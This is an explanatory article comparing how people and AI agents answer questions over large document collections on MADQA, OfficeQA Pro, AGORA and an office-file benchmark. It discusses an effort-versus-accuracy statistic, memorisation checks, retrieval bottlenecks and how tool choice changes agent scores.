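To measure how accuracy changes with effort, the team sorts a solver's questions from the fewest steps to the most and keeps a running total. Each right answer adds 1 minus the solver's average accuracy, and each wrong answer subtracts the average. If yⱼ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ȳ is the average, the total after k questions is

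D(k) = Σ (yⱼ − ȳ), summed over the k questions that took the fewest steps.

The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of D minus the lowest. If a solver gets eight of ten questions right and the two failures are the questions that took the longest, D climbs to 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and falls back to 0, so the statistic is 1.6. If the failures are instead the third and eighth questions, D stays between −0.4 and 0.4, and the statistic is 0.8. A low score means that accuracy was about the same on short and long searches.

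On a measure of how strongly accuracy depends on the number of searches, people scored 14.6, Gemini 3 Pro 25.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 35.1 and GPT-5 52.6. With 500 questions and 82% accuracy, the highest possible score is about 73, and chance alone would give about 11 if effort had nothing to do with accuracy. So people's accuracy hardly depended on how many searches they made, while GPT-5's fell steeply as it made more searches.

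The statistic doesn't show that the later searches were wasted. Hard questions take longer, and any solver fails more of them. People were right on 86% of the questions they answered in under a minute and 68% of those that took over ten minutes. An agent that sensibly kept trying on hard questions and eventually got a few right would also have a high score. Extra searches raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 12% to over 80%.

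In the ICML talk, Borchmann and colleagues say that agents solve problems "5 times less efficiently" than people, but the ratio depends on the measure. It is about four for the first-search figures and less than two for the Kuiper scores of people and Gemini 3 Pro.

Good searchers also changed their queries more. The team turned each query into a vector and measured the distance between consecutive queries. Claude Sonnet 4.5's queries changed most, by 0.38 per step, while GPT-4.1 Nano's changed by 0.10, little more than a rewording. When the first search missed, Claude eventually found the right document over 90% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1 Nano.

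### Guessing without the documents

The documents are public, so a model may have read them in training. To check this, the team gave six models the test questions without the documents and told them to guess. The models were right 11.2% of the time on average, from 9.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 15.2% for GPT-5. About three points of that average come from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, and the other eight must come from knowledge. For instance, GPT-5 correctly answered that the restaurant Chicken Annie's Original opened in 1934.

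Subtracting 11 points from a model's score would overcorrect for memory, because the model could probably use the documents to answer most of the questions it can answer from memory. Memory helps only where the search or the reading fails. If a model would fail 20% of the questions without memory and could recall the answers to one in eight of those, memory would add 2.5 points. That is a small gain, but it could separate two models that would otherwise tie. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't among the six models.

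### What the right pages add

In a second condition, people got the correct pages with each question, so they didn't have to search. Their accuracy rose from 82.2% to 99.4%. The near-perfect score suggests that MADQA has very few faulty reference answers, unlike HybridQA.

Borchmann and colleagues read the gain as the loss from imperfect search and call retrieval the main bottleneck, but the human errors suggest otherwise. When people searched for themselves, they missed the right document on 2.2% of questions and found the right document but missed the right page on another 4.6%. On 9.4%, they marked at least one correct page as evidence and still answered wrongly. So in more than half of the errors that the supplied pages removed, the person had already found a correct page. In some of these cases, the person may have found only one of two needed pages. In others, the supplied page probably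 helped by showing the reader where to look.

The team didn't run this condition on the models in the comparison, so the 17 points don't show how much those models would gain from better search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the right document on only 4.0% of questions and misread a correct page on 8.6%, so it would still make many of its errors with perfect search.

### One model with three kinds of tool

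The tie between people and Gemini 3 Pro holds for one set of tools. The team also ran the models with a commercial file-search service, which searches automatically once per question, and as *recursive language models*, which write code to go through the whole text and call copies of themselves to read parts of it.

| Model | Keyword search, many steps | File-search service | Code over the whole text |
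|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2 | 78.6 | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6 | | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.8 | 50.0 | 64.2 |

GPT-5.2's score varies by nearly 18 points depending on the tool it uses, as much as people gained from having the right pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more freedom when it could run code over the whole text, but it scored ten points lower than with a simple keyword search, and the run cost $850.

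### Treasury bulletins

Unlike MADQA, *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) gave both people and agents the right pages. The test comes from researchers at Databricks, a data company, and uses 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins from 1939 onwards, with many nested tables, footnotes and revised figures. One question asks for the slope and intercept, to three decimal places, of a straight line fitted to federal income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942.

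Three annotators answered 30 randomly chosen questions. They had written questions for the test, but none answered their own. The three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives average accuracy and minutes per question.

| | Whole archive | Right pages supplied |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34.6% (31.4 min) | 51.1% (19.2 min) |
| Agents, original PDFs | 50.0% (15.4 min) | 71.1% (5.3 min) |
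| Agents, PDFs converted to text | 56.7% (3.5 min) | 72.2% (2.1 min) |

The agents were more accurate and faster than people in every condition. On the whole archive with the original PDFs, they led by 15 percentage points. That is between four and five questions out of 30, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

Given the right pages, people scored 99.4% on MADQA but only 51.1% here. MADQA's answers are already on the page, whereas the answers here have to be calculated, often in several steps, and had to match the reference exactly. People most often failed by picking a similar but wrong figure, such as total public debt securities instead of total *interest-bearing* public debt. They also made typing errors, such as 0.8525 for 0.88525, which the agents never made because they calculated with code. The agents typically failed by misreading numbers in the PDFs, which people read without difficulty.

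People gained 16.5 points from having the right pages, and agents with the original PDFs gained a similar 21.1. People's gain may be slightly inflated because they had already tried each question once with the whole archive.

The 30 questions came from a pool of 246. OfficeQA Pro consists of the 133 hardest questions in that pool and leaves out every question that two strong agents had both answered correctly. There is no human score for that set. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent with the original PDFs, scoring 48.1% against 36.1% for GPT-5.4. In May, OpenAI reported 50% for GPT-5.5 in *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026), presumably also with the original PDFs, because GPT-5.4 had already scored 56.4% with converted text. OpenAI also cites a 46% reduction in errors from GPT-5.4, but this can't mean 46% fewer wrong answers, because GPT-5.4 would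 then have scored only about 7%.

### Where people still led

*AGORA* (June 2026) gives the opposite result. Graduate researchers answered 40 questions about collections of workplace documents, using a text editor and the same text search as the agents. They got 33 questions right (82.5%), and the strongest model got 24 (60.0%). The questions require moving between files, reconciling them and doing arithmetic, but not specialist knowledge.

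With 40 questions, each score has a margin of error of 12 to 15 points, but a lead of nine questions is unlikely to be pure chance. The researchers then followed the intended steps for all 40 questions and confirmed every reference answer, though some questions could still have more than one reasonable reading.

Differences in tools may explain part of the contrast with OfficeQA. In AGORA, people and agents had the same search tool. In OfficeQA, the annotators used a website with basic keyword search, while the agents could run code over the Treasury files. OfficeQA's questions also require exact calculation, which computers do well. The three comparisons used different people, models and questions, so they don't show which of these differences mattered most.

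People's scores also depend heavily on the kind of file. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), annotators who used office software at a professional level scored 78.6% on questions about Word documents, 68.3% on PowerPoint slides and 45.9% on Excel spreadsheets. Only one person answered each question, and the annotators covered only 76% of the Excel questions, so the spreadsheet score is the least certain. But the 33-point gap between Word documents and spreadsheets is about twice the gain from having the right pages on MADQA, and a single human score for a test that mixes both file types would depend mostly on the proportion of each.
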